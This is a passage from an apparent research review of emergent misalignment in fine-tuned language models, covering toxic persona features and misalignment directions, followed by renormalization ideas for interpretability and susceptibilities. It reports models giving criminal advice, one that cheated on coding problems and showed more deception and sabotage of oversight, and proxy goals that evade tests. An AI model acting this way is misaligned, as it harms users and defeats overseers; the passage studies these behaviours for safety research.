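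In a companion study, Soligo and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations. They averaged the activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. Models that had learned from different harmful datasets yielded similar directions, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means identical. To remove a direction v̂ of length one from an activation h, researchers compute

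h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

and this made the models less misaligned.

These results show that a change along one direction can cause broad misalignment, but not yet that one number describes the outcome. The size of the change, a·x, differs from question to question, and later layers can turn the same change into different behavior depending on the context.

### Personas learned from text

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI offer an explanation of why the effect is so broad. They applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data. From the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, they selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly when added or subtracted. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting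 it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

They suggest that a model learns many characters from the text it reads before fine-tuning. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code, so strengthening that character lowers the training loss. The character's other traits then also appear in answers about money or boredom. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

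The change in GPT-4o's toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all the training domains that Wang and colleagues examined. However, they had used many of the same misaligned models to find the feature, which makes the result less impressive. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakens other features and that restoring some of them re-aligns the model. Many of the features that re-align it best do little to misalign the original model when suppressed, so they are not simply the toxic persona feature with its sign reversed.

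### Whether the broad solution is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing its other behavior. In 2026, Soligo and colleagues argued that the general solution, broad misalignment, is easier to learn than this narrow one because it is more efficient and more stable. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change in the weights lowers the loss a lot, and stable if small disturbances to the weights raise the loss only a little. The weight penalty in grokking also favors efficient solutions, and the local learning coefficient measures something close to stability.

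Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules to try to reach a narrower solution. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model with a similar or lower training loss. This fits the argument, but they acknowledge that all their runs may have ended in the same minimum.

Drake and Eberstadt found a case where the model learns the narrow solution instead of the general one. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code, both with adapters of different ranks and by adjusting all the weights. A higher-rank adapter has more adjustable numbers. They then measured how far the change in the model's activations pointed toward a misalignment direction like Soligo's.

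| Training method | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| All weights | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter cannot build a separate circuit for insecure code and strengthens an existing persona instead, while full training has the capacity to build one. The pattern depends on the data and the model. After full training on bad medical advice, about 22% of answers were misaligned, and full training on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o. Smaller Qwen models did not show the peak at low rank. Which solution is "easier" therefore depends on the training data, the model and the training method, and a forecast would have to include all three.

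### Order parameters for answers

Researchers can also describe the transition without looking inside the model. Arnold and Lörch proposed in 2025 to build order parameters from a language model's output distribution, the probabilities it gives to its possible answers. The mathematics is easiest to see with the total variation distance,

D = ½ Σ |q(y) − p(y)|

where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. D is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the old and new answers do not overlap at all.

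An order parameter keeps only one aspect of each answer, such as whether it is harmful. The distance calculated from that aspect can never exceed D, so dividing it by D gives the share of the whole change that the aspect captures. Suppose a model's answers change like this:

| Kind of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short and harmless | 50% | 70% |
| Long and harmless | 50% | 10% |
| Short and harmful | 0% | 20% |

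The total distance is ½(20 + 40 + 20) = 40 points. The share of harmful answers rises by 20 points, which accounts for half of the change. The share of short answers rises by 40 points, from 50% to 90%, which accounts for all of it. These proportions add up to more than 100% because the new harmful answers are also short. A researcher who looked only at harmfulness would see a real change but might miss that the model had mainly learned to give short answers.

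The choice of aspect matters even among kinds of misbehavior. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and measured eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on 3,202 test items. They left out items from the same domain as the training data. For each behavior they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r and r′ are its rates before and after training. If deception rises from 60% to 80%, then Δ is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, or half of the possible increase.

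The rate on Betley's eight questions correlated well with the average of these shifts (rank correlation 0.84 across the 104 models). It was worse at predicting which behaviors had changed, leaving 40.5% of the variation in the models' profiles unexplained. Among pairs of models with the same rate, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behavior. The rate explained 79% of the variance in hostility toward humans but only 28% of the variance in deception.

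One number can therefore summarize how much a model has changed, but knowing more about the model would still help predict how it will misbehave. Wang and colleagues observed the same in GPT-4o. Versions trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control or violated privacy, while versions trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the unexplained variation may come from random seeds.

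### The 2026 robustness challenge

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) most directly challenge the idea of an abrupt, one-dimensional transition. They tested whether a model can switch back and forth between aligned and misaligned behavior, and whether the adapter's rotation marks each switch. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, in three phases. Some runs trained on risky, then safe, then risky answers, and others on safe, then risky, then safe ones. They used both rank-1 and rank-32 adapters. Every 25 steps, they sampled 50 answers to each of Betley's eight questions.

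Training on risky answers did produce emergent misalignment. At first it also seemed easy to reverse, since about 40 safe examples re-aligned the model, which then stayed aligned when training on risky answers resumed. Wang and colleagues had similarly re-aligned GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. But Rao and colleagues noticed that their own safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the re-aligned model could become misaligned again.

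They conclude that rapid realignment largely disappears once answer lengths match, but they still saw realignment happen quickly with matched answers. Their results support a narrower claim, that the apparent resistance to renewed misalignment came from the difference in length. They did not test GPT-4o or secure code, so the earlier OpenAI result stands, although a length-matched version of it would be worth running.

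The internal transition was also unreliable. With the rank-1 adapter, the rotation measure peaked at about step 200 of the first risky phase, but the misalignment rate did not change at that point. In later phases the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The measure therefore cannot serve as an order parameter for misalignment.

This evidence is limited because Rao and colleagues studied one model, mostly with one dataset, and report no repeated runs with different seeds. They also compare the peak in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from the rank-32 adapter. A later phase might not need another sharp turn, because the adapter could move back and forth along a direction it had already learned. The results are therefore strong evidence against the rotation as a general sign of misalignment, but much weaker evidence against the directions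 other researchers found in the activations.

Rao and colleagues do not deny that emergent misalignment exists, and experiments with matched controls support its existence. Drake and Eberstadt produced it by training on insecure code in four further runs with different seeds, while the rate of misaligned answers after training on secure code stayed near zero. The meaning of a low rate is less clear. For *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on unusual but harmless preferences. Of 918 coherent answers from a model trained on aesthetic preferences, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned, which is about the same rate as in some models trained on insecure code. A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned malice from malicious data.

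### Predicting answers to new questions

A macroscopic variable should predict how a misaligned model will answer a question that researchers have not yet asked it. The training data turn out to matter as much as any general direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took 822 questions from real users and measured how far each lay from the training prompts in the activations of the original model:

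distance = 1 − cos(activation for the question, average activation for the training prompts)

After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data. The rank correlation between a question's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Researchers can calculate the distance without a fine-tuned model, so they can use it to rank questions before the misbehavior exists. However, Li, Dai and colleagues calculated the correlation for groups of up to 20 questions, which averages out much of the noise, and they report the result from the network layer where it worked best. For individual questions, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict between 20% and 50% of the variance in alignment scores from the model's activations before fine-tuning.

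The predictions also become unreliable when a question's wording changes slightly. Li, Dai and colleagues added random words or word fragments to the end of each of Betley's questions, which hardly changed its meaning but could considerably change how harmful the answers were. In three models, the distance had almost no correlation with these changes in harmfulness. The general misalignment direction had a correlation of 0.69 in one model, 0.34 in another and −0.06 in the third. A direction that they fitted to each fine-tuned model's own answers correlated better (0.53 to 0.75), but fitting it requires testing the misaligned model first.

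### Transfer between models

The similar directions that Soligo and colleagues found came from datasets with a similar format. Li, Dai and colleagues compared directions in Olmo-3.1-32B after training it separately on different datasets. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal, at −0.04. Removing the medically trained model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%, so a direction found with one dataset can't be relied on to correct a model trained on another.

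Drake and Eberstadt reached a milder conclusion for Qwen2.5-32B: they describe the persona as a set of partly overlapping directions. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. After they corrected for this, the similarity between the directions for financial and extreme-sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The directions for insecure code and medical advice still had a similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between directions for insecure code with different seeds.

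Misalignment directions transfer to some extent between related models. When Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from one model and added it to another that shared only the original pretraining, 2.8% of the answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. But being able to steer a trained model with a direction does not mean the direction can be used to control training. When they pushed a 7-billion-parameter model's activations away from the misalignment direction throughout training on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate rose from 24% to 50%, apparently because training compensated for the push. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) similarly reports that constraining selected features suppressed misalignment during one pass through the data, but that it came back when training continued.

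### Warning before the behavior appears

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The experiment compares separate models and does not follow one model over time. If a developer trained only on the 5% mixture, the signal would be either a false alarm or a sign of misbehavior that the test had missed.

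The second possibility is realistic. Wang and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature had become more active, and it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests.

Drake and Eberstadt tried to explain which datasets cause broad misalignment by measuring how strongly the training loss responds to a small push along the misalignment direction. The response was 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for sports advice, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice. The misalignment rates after full training had the same ranking, at 0.1%, 6.4%, 13.9% and 21.7% respectively. The match is suggestive, but a random ordering of four datasets would have a 1 in 24 chance of being right. They also measured the responses in models that had finished training, so an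 engineer could not have used them to forecast misalignment.

### A disposition or a goal

Nearly all this evidence concerns a broad disposition, meaning a tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations. A goal would also direct a system's choices toward an outcome. When circumstances change, a system with a goal changes its actions to reach the same outcome, as the Sokoban agent did when it took another route but still put every box on a target.

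The usual tests of emergent misalignment score single answers, so they can reveal little about whether a model's behavior is organized around a goal. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. A villain in a story might say this, but saying it would not help the model achieve a goal of its own. A model trying to gain power might do better to give sound advice and keep the user's trust. Sabotaging oversight is closer to goal-directed behavior, but a model might do it to avoid being caught cheating, to gain control or because it is imitating a character who would.

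The carts could also have a broad disposition, such as recklessness. A direction in their activations might control it, and might predict collisions on wards the carts had never seen. But the direction would not show whether a reckless cart follows lamps or nurses.

Researchers could test whether a persona feature provides information about goals by giving misaligned models longer tasks in which gaining money, gaining control and harming the user require different actions. They would compare models with equally active persona features but different training data. If these models consistently pursued the same outcome, even after the researchers blocked the easiest way to reach it, the feature would provide information about a goal. If they pursued different outcomes, or none consistently, it would measure only how badly a model tends to behave.

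## Renormalization as a way to decide which details of a network matter

Researchers found the toxic persona feature by comparing models, then measured how much of the models' behavior it explained. Physicists have a more systematic way to look for the few quantities that matter, called renormalization. They repeatedly average out the finest remaining detail in a description and calculate how the rest must change to compensate. They keep the quantities whose influence grows and drop the others. If a network's goal were such a quantity, researchers might be able to find it without first guessing what it is.

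### Thinning out a chain of spins

The simplest example is a chain of tiny magnets, called spins, each of which points up (+1) or down (−1). Physicists call this the one-dimensional Ising model. Neighboring spins tend to agree, and a coupling K sets how strongly. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(K Σ s_i s_(i+1))

where s_i is the direction of spin i. The correlation between neighbors, meaning the average of s_i s_(i+1), is tanh K, a function that rises from 0 at K = 0 toward 1 for large K. At K = 1 it is 0.76, so neighbors agree 88% of the time.

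Now remove every second spin from the description by adding up the probabilities of its two directions. Spins that used to be two places apart become neighbors. Correlations multiply along the chain, so the correlation between these new neighbors is 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58. The remaining spins form another chain of the same kind, with a coupling K′ that satisfies

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

The coupling starts at K = 1 and falls to about 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. By then only every eighth spin is left, and these spins are almost independent. The thinned chain still gives exactly the right statistics for the spins it contains.

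*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) divides each step of renormalization into two parts. Physicists first remove detail below some resolution, then rescale the variables and couplings so that the coarser description still gives the right values for large-scale measurements.

Physicists can eliminate detail in many ways, and the choice of method matters. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019) describes a method for grids of spins that replaces each 2 × 2 block with the average of its four spins. If physicists instead sum out spins in a two-dimensional grid, the exact result contains couplings between distant spins and is hard to use. Deleting those couplings makes the description approximate.

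### Relevant variables and universality

A variable is relevant if a small change in it grows as the description becomes coarser, irrelevant if the change shrinks, and marginal if the change does neither. Physicists usually classify variables this way near a fixed point, which is a description that another step of coarse-graining leaves unchanged.

The chain has two fixed points. At the first, K = 0 and the spins are independent. The coupling is irrelevant near this point, since a coupling of 0.1 falls to about 0.01 in one step. At the second, K is infinite and all spins agree. If one pair of neighbors in 1,000 disagrees, about two pairs in 1,000 disagree after one step, and 32% do after nine. The rate of disagreement is therefore relevant near this point, and it determines the chain's large-scale behavior even though it is tiny at first.

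Renormalization removes other details. After one step, a chain whose couplings alternate between 1.5 and 0.76 becomes a uniform chain with a coupling of 0.66, and so does the chain that started with K = 1 throughout. When systems with different details share large-scale behavior, physicists call this universality and group the systems into universality classes.

Physicists are usually interested in large-scale behavior, so they agree on what "relevant" means. But the thinned chain would be useless to someone who wanted to know the direction of a particular spin that had been summed out.

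### Boltzmann machines and large-scale features

In *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014), Mehta and Schwab connected renormalization to a type of network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. It has visible units v, which hold the data, and hidden units h, and it assigns each combination a probability proportional to

exp(Σ a_i v_i + Σ b_j h_j + Σ W_ij v_i h_j)

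Training adjusts a, b and W so that the distribution of the visible units, after summing over the hidden units, matches that of the data as closely as possible. Engineers can then build a deep stack by using the hidden units of each machine as the data for the next.

The physicist Leo Kadanoff had developed a renormalization scheme that also introduces a layer of new, coarser spins and adjusts their couplings to the original ones. Mehta and Schwab showed that the two constructions correspond exactly, with hidden units acting as the coarse spins. They illustrated the mapping on one- and two-dimensional Ising models and suggested that deep networks extract relevant features by a generalized form of renormalization. In this mapping, each layer gives a coarser description of the data than the one before.

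Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick objected in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) that renormalization resembles supervised learning, in which somebody specifies the answers, because physicists decide beforehand to preserve large-scale properties. A Boltzmann machine is trained only to reproduce the data, and the features that help with this need not be large-scale. They add that the accuracy of a renormalization scheme has no meaning until someone names the macroscopic variables of interest. In their view, whether to call a procedure renormalization is a matter of words, and the open question is "whether or not semantics has teeth".

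Schwab and Mehta responded with a comment the same year. Greenspan and colleagues cite both papers for an intermediate conclusion, that without further assumptions, Boltzmann machines do not always find the large-scale features that physicists look for. Even an exact formal correspondence may not determine what a trained machine will learn. *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group and Deep Learning in the Ising Model* (2023), a thesis on the same question, describes a mathematical mapping for the one-dimensional Ising model but only similarities for the two-dimensional one. Boltzmann machines have also proved difficult to scale, and modern systems rarely use them.

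Koch-Janusz and Ringel took the objection into account in 2018 by building the criterion into the method. Their algorithm uses a few hidden variables to summarize a small region of a system, choosing them to carry as much information as possible about a distant region. A buffer zone between the two regions filters out short-range correlations. Greenspan and colleagues report that later versions worked on several non-trivial physical systems. The algorithm can find the large-scale variables by itself, but only because its inventors chose distance as the criterion for what matters.

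### From layer to layer

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2022) treats the depth of a network as the scale. It replaces the individual neurons in each layer with statistics, such as how similar the activations for two inputs are, and calculates how these statistics change from one layer to the next.

The main effect appears in a deep linear network, where each neuron computes z_i = Σ W_ij z_j from the n neurons in the layer before, with random weights of variance C/n. Each layer multiplies both the average squared activation and the average squared difference between the activations for two inputs by C, so they stay stable only when C = 1. Over 50 layers, C = 1.1 increases both about 117-fold, while C = 0.9 reduces them to 0.5% of their original values.

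Nonlinear networks have an ordered phase, in which different inputs become indistinguishable in the late layers, and a chaotic phase, in which nearly identical inputs become unrelated. Engineers can use the theory to choose starting weights on the boundary between the two phases, which prevents gradients from vanishing or exploding.

Other physicists describe networks with field theories, the mathematics they use for particles and materials. In work by Halverson, Maiti and Stoner, the field is the network's output as a function of its input. At infinite width this output follows a Gaussian distribution, and finite width adds interaction terms. When the weights are independent, a term that contains r factors of the output is proportional to

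1 / N^(r/2 − 1)

where N is the width. At a width of 100, the factor is 1/100 for four outputs and 1/10,000 for six, so a theorist can often stop after the first correction. Grosvenor and Jefferson instead built a field theory for the activations inside a network. Greenspan and colleagues point out that it ignores the output and that current versions describe only untrained networks.

The flow from layer to layer also describes networks before training, when a cart does not yet have a goal. It can help show whether a difference between two images will survive to the last layer, as it must for a cart to learn from that difference. But the variance C applies equally to images of lamps and images of nurses.

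### Weak modes as extra noise

A theory of what networks learn has to include the training data. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024) do this in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* for very wide networks in the lazy regime, where training is equivalent to a statistical method called Gaussian process regression.

They write the function that the network should learn as a sum of modes φ_k(x), which are uncorrelated patterns over the inputs. Each mode has an eigenvalue λ_k, which measures how much networks vary along it before training. If y_k is the amount of the mode in the target, then in the simplest approximation the trained network contains on average

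f_k = y_k · λ_k / (λ_k + σ²/n)

where n is the number of training examples and σ² is the variance of the noise that the method allows for. A larger σ² makes the network fit the data less closely, so it also acts as regularization.

With σ² = 1 and n = 100, the ratio σ²/n is 0.01. The network learns 91% of a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.1, half of one with 0.01, and only 1% of one with 0.0001. The data barely affect modes with eigenvalues far below σ²/n.

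Howard and colleagues remove these unlearnable modes one thin slice at a time, starting with the weakest. The modes do not disappear without a trace. An unlearnable mode could still contribute to the output at each training example, by an amount that the data cannot pin down. For the remaining modes, this uncertainty has the same effect as noise. When the features have a roughly Gaussian distribution, the new noise variance is simply

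σ_c² = σ² + c

where c is the sum of the eigenvalues removed. Suppose there are 5,000 modes with an eigenvalue of 0.0001. Together they add 0.5 and raise the noise from 1 to 1.5. The network then learns only 40% of the mode with an eigenvalue of 0.01, instead of 50%. The process stops at the first learnable mode, so the amount of data determines how coarse the final description is.

Applied to data whose eigenvalues fall as a power of k,

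λ_k ∝ k^(−(1+α))

the same argument leads to a scaling law. With no noise except what the removed modes supply, the number of learnable modes grows in proportion to n, and the loss falls as n^(−α). If α is 0.5, a hundred times as much data reduces the loss tenfold. Other theorists had already derived this exponent in a different way, so the result is a check on the method rather than a new forecast. Howard and colleagues call their derivation heuristic.

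Their new prediction concerns features that are not Gaussian. The extra noise can then be stronger for some inputs than for others, and the network effectively gives less weight to the noisier examples. To test this, they used a regression method that can represent only two patterns, x and x² − 1, and gave it the target

x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x

Over normally distributed inputs, this target has no correlation with either pattern, so the standard theory predicts an average output of zero. But the second pattern is unlearnable in their setup and adds noise mainly where x is far from zero. Examples near zero therefore count for more, and the target correlates with x there. Simulations with 100 data points, averaged over many datasets, showed the small effect that the renormalized theory predicts. With their default settings, the predicted slope is no larger than 0.03, while the target's typical size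 is about 11. They did not train a neural network.

Berman, Klinger and Stapleton apply a similar idea to a network's parameters. They rank directions in parameter space by Fisher information, which measures how much the model's output distribution changes when the parameters move in a given direction. They then discard directions, starting with those that the data barely constrain.

| Work | What it averages out | What sets the scale | Test or use |
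|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and Schwab | Spins in the data | Layer of the stack | One- and two-dimensional Ising models |
| Roberts, Yaida and Hanin | Individual neurons in a layer | Depth | Choosing starting weights |
| Howard and colleagues | Weak modes of the output | Eigenvalue of the mode | Simulated regression with 100 points |
| Berman, Klinger and Stapleton | Parameters that the data barely constrain | Fisher information | Pruning a toy autoencoder |

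### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues, 12 researchers who mostly work in physics or interpretability, want to turn this scattered work into tools for AI safety. Their paper is a research agenda with no new experiments. They hope to use renormalization as a guide to which questions an interpretability method should answer and how the method might fail, but they do not claim that neural networks are renormalizable in the strict sense of field theory.

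They distinguish implicit renormalization, which the network performs, from explicit renormalization, which researchers perform on the network. Their clearest example of the implicit kind is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The noise level is the scale. At high noise the model settles the overall composition, and at low noise it fills in textures and edges. In language models, the topic of a text changes slowly while grammar changes from word to word, but the scale is less clear. It might be the length of the context or the strength of correlations between activations, and these could order the details differently.

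Research on diffusion models also offers one of the better tests of this way of thinking. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart studied artificial data with a known hierarchy, in which a class determines large parts, which determine smaller parts. The theory predicts that when noise is added to an example and a diffusion model removes it, the original class survives up to a critical amount of noise but not beyond it. According to Greenspan and colleagues, Sclocchi and colleagues confirmed this transition on real data. Here a meaningful property, the class of an image, does behave like a large-scale variable, but the hierarchy of the data put it at the top.

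Explicit renormalization includes pruning neurons, grouping them into clusters or keeping only the strongest modes. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few candidate features, also count as explicit renormalization. When researchers give an autoencoder more features, a general "scientist" feature may split into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues compare adding features to examining a physical system at a finer resolution, where quantities that looked identical become distinguishable.

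Each kind of renormalization has a cutoff, beyond which it leaves out finer detail. A network's implicit cutoff is the finest structure it has learned, which depends on its size, data and training. The explicit cutoff comes from the tool used to analyze the network, for example from the number of features in an autoencoder. The explicit cutoff should be no finer than the implicit one, or the tool may divide a feature into pieces that have no role in the network's computation.

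Current autoencoders give no way to tell when this has happened. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can find different features, and either may omit important ones or pick up patterns that accompany a computation without taking part in it. Newer "Matryoshka" autoencoders address part of the problem by nesting small sets of features inside larger ones. The small sets tend to learn coarse features, and the larger sets add finer ones. This makes the order of features less arbitrary, but it does not guarantee that the omitted features are harmless.

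That guarantee is the main aim of the agenda. Greenspan and colleagues call the property they need separation of scales. Let X be a behavior of interest, z the internal state of the network and δ any change confined to the directions that a scheme has declared irrelevant. The guarantee would be

|X(z + δ) − X(z)| ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. It would cover rare and potentially catastrophic changes as well as typical ones. They also describe a weaker, probabilistic version that they consider more achievable, in which the coarse variables contain nearly all the information about X and the finer ones add little. This is close to the test for a macroscopic variable, with a bound on the remaining error.

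A renormalization scheme for networks needs a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, one or more behaviors to preserve and an acceptable error. It should return fewer features, ranked by relevance, and a bound on the effect of everything it left out. Nobody has built one for a realistic network. As future work, Greenspan and colleagues propose to start with a toy model whose data have a known hierarchy, then develop a general tool that would make renormalization usable in practice, as autoencoders did for earlier ideas about features. They expect rigorous bounds to hold in toy models first and acknowledge that these may weaken in realistic networks. They also acknowledge that the tool may require too much compute for the largest models, and that networks may have nothing like the fixed points of physics.

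They also list work that appeared while they were writing, including a less idealized theory by Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025), a method for identifying features from a network's gradients, and software that generates hierarchical datasets. These contribute to the program, but none provides the proposed guarantee.

### Could a goal be a relevant variable?

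Learned goals are, in one respect, promising candidates for details that still matter after averaging. A system by definition steers consistently toward a learned goal, so the goal's effects should add up while random ones partly cancel. Suppose a cart moves 1 centimeter toward its goal per step on average, with a random wobble of 10 centimeters. After 100 steps, the drift and the accumulated wobble are both about 1 meter. After 10,000 steps, the drift is about 100 meters and the wobble only about 10 meters, so the goal is easier to distinguish from the random movement when an observer averages over a longer period.

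However, this calculation coarse-grains the cart's behavior over time, not its network. It also works only on wards where the lamp and the nurse are apart. In training, both carts drift toward the same door, so no amount of averaging can distinguish them.

A goal would be a relevant variable of the network only if some coarse description of the internals preserved whatever makes the two carts differ. Forecasting the goal from the recipe would also require a form of universality, so that changing the seed or width left the goal the same. The 100 BERT models are evidence against assuming this, because they differed only in their seeds but relied on a shortcut to very different degrees. Universality might still hold in a weaker form, where networks fall into a few classes, one for each goal, and the class depends on chance, much like whether a magnet ends up pointing up or down.

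### A rare feature can decide the outcome

The main objection to this approach is that a feature can vary very little in training and still decide what a network does elsewhere. Let the lamp signal be +1 if the lit lamp is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and define the nurse signal in the same way. Two combinations carry the same information:

s = ½(lamp + nurse)

d = ½(lamp − nurse)

A cart that follows the lamp computes the lamp signal, s + d, and a cart that follows the nurse computes the nurse signal, s − d. Their goals differ only in the sign in front of d.

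If the lamp and the nurse are on different sides in one of 1,000 training episodes, s accounts for 99.9% of the variance in the signals and d for 0.1%. A method that ranks directions by variance would keep s and discard d. The simplified description would reproduce almost everything either cart does in training, but it would be the same for both carts. On a ward where the lamp and the nurse are on different sides, s is zero, so the description would not predict a turn in either direction.

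Ranking parameters by Fisher information on the training data leads to the same mistake. For a linear cart, the information about the weight on d is about 1,000 times smaller than the information about the weight on s.

The formulas of Howard and colleagues help to explain why this matters for individual carts. When a mode is too weak to learn, its average contribution is close to zero, but trained networks still vary along it about as much as they did before training. Take carts that receive reward for following the lamp, with weights on d that start from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the learning method allows for noise of variance 1, then after k episodes in which the lamp and the nurse disagree, the weights have

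mean k/(k + 1) and variance 1/(k + 1)

With no such episodes, half of the carts on a disputed ward go to the lamp and half go to the nurse, however many ordinary episodes they have seen. After one such episode, 76% go to the lamp, and after ten, 99.9% do. A theorist who had removed d at the start could not have calculated these percentages.

Their renormalization procedure is also least reliable for such a feature. It assumes that features are Gaussian or nearly so, and it excludes heavy-tailed distributions, in which rare values lie far from the average. In this example d has such a distribution, because it is zero in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and ±1 in the remaining one.

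A bound on the effect of the discarded directions would not automatically help either, because it would cover only changes up to some size δ. In training, d has a standard deviation of about 0.03. A researcher might prove that changes in d of up to three standard deviations shift the cart's output by no more than 0.1. The proof would be correct, but it would not cover a disputed ward, where d is 1 or −1, about 30 standard deviations from its average.

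Greenspan and colleagues recognize a version of this problem. Physicists call a variable dangerously irrelevant if it shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behavior, so setting it to zero gives the wrong answer. The agenda lists such variables as one of four reasons a scheme might fail. The others are a scale that does not match the network's own hierarchy, a badly chosen cutoff, and a notion of relevance that does not fit the computation.

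### Ranking features by their effect

Greenspan and colleagues define a feature's relevance by its effect on chosen behaviors, which need not depend on how much the feature varies in training. In principle, this definition answers the objection. If the engineers choose to preserve which way the cart turns when the lamp and the nurse are on different sides, d becomes the most relevant variable, because removing it changes that behavior completely. Susceptibilities, which measure how strongly parts of a network respond to small changes in the data, are one way to rank features by this kind of relevance.

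But the engineers must choose the behavior in advance, and if they already suspect the nurse, an ordinary behavioral test will show them where the cart goes. A ranking based on known behaviors may discard the features that produce a proxy goal nobody has thought of. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's remark about accuracy also applies here: we can judge a scheme only against variables that someone has named.

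The method could still add to the behavioral test, because a proven bound would cover every ward where the ignored features stay within the stated range, not just the one tested. The ranking would also identify the feature responsible, which engineers could then monitor or try to change.

Engineers could avoid naming a behavior by ranking features according to how much the output changes per unit of the feature, regardless of how often the feature occurs. In the linear cart, s and d would then tie for first place. But large networks are sensitive to many small changes that rarely or never occur naturally, such as the tiny alterations that fool image classifiers. The list of features to keep might become so long that the description would hardly be simpler than the network. To shorten it, the engineers would have to decide which unfamiliar situations, such as a nurse at the other end of the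 corridor, are realistic enough to matter.

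## Using statistical responses to locate structure inside a network

Physicists often learn about the inside of a material by disturbing it slightly and measuring the response. A magnetic susceptibility, for example, is the rate at which a material's magnetization M changes when they apply a weak field H:

χ = dM/dH at H = 0

A material's magnetic susceptibility is positive if the material reinforces the applied field and negative if it opposes it. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. It replaces the field with a small change in the training data, and the magnetization with a quantity that belongs to one part of the network, such as an attention head. The method connects the statistical and mechanistic levels of description directly, because it starts from statistics of the data and ends with particular components of one network.

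### Calculating a response without retraining

Suppose engineers replace a small share h of a language model's training text with computer code. Retraining the model for every change like this would take a lot of computation. Baker and colleagues instead consider many parameter settings near the trained one, w*, and calculate how the change would alter the probability of each setting. As in singular learning theory, the probability of a setting w is proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), here multiplied by a factor that is larger for settings closer to w*. They sample settings with the same procedure used to estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC).

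For each attention head they track

φ(w) = L(w) − L(w*)

while holding all parameters outside the head fixed. The average of φ is closely related to the head's own LLC, so its response shows roughly how the head's complexity would change with the data.

In the new mixture, the loss is L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on code minus the loss on the original text. This multiplies the probability of each setting by about 1 − nβhΔL, so settings that predict code badly become less probable. The average of φ changes only if φ and ΔL vary together. Dividing the change by nβh gives the susceptibility,

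χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

which researchers can estimate from samples for the original data alone.

Suppose four sampled settings of head A give these values, in arbitrary units:

| Setting | φ | ΔL for code | ΔL for legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 5 |

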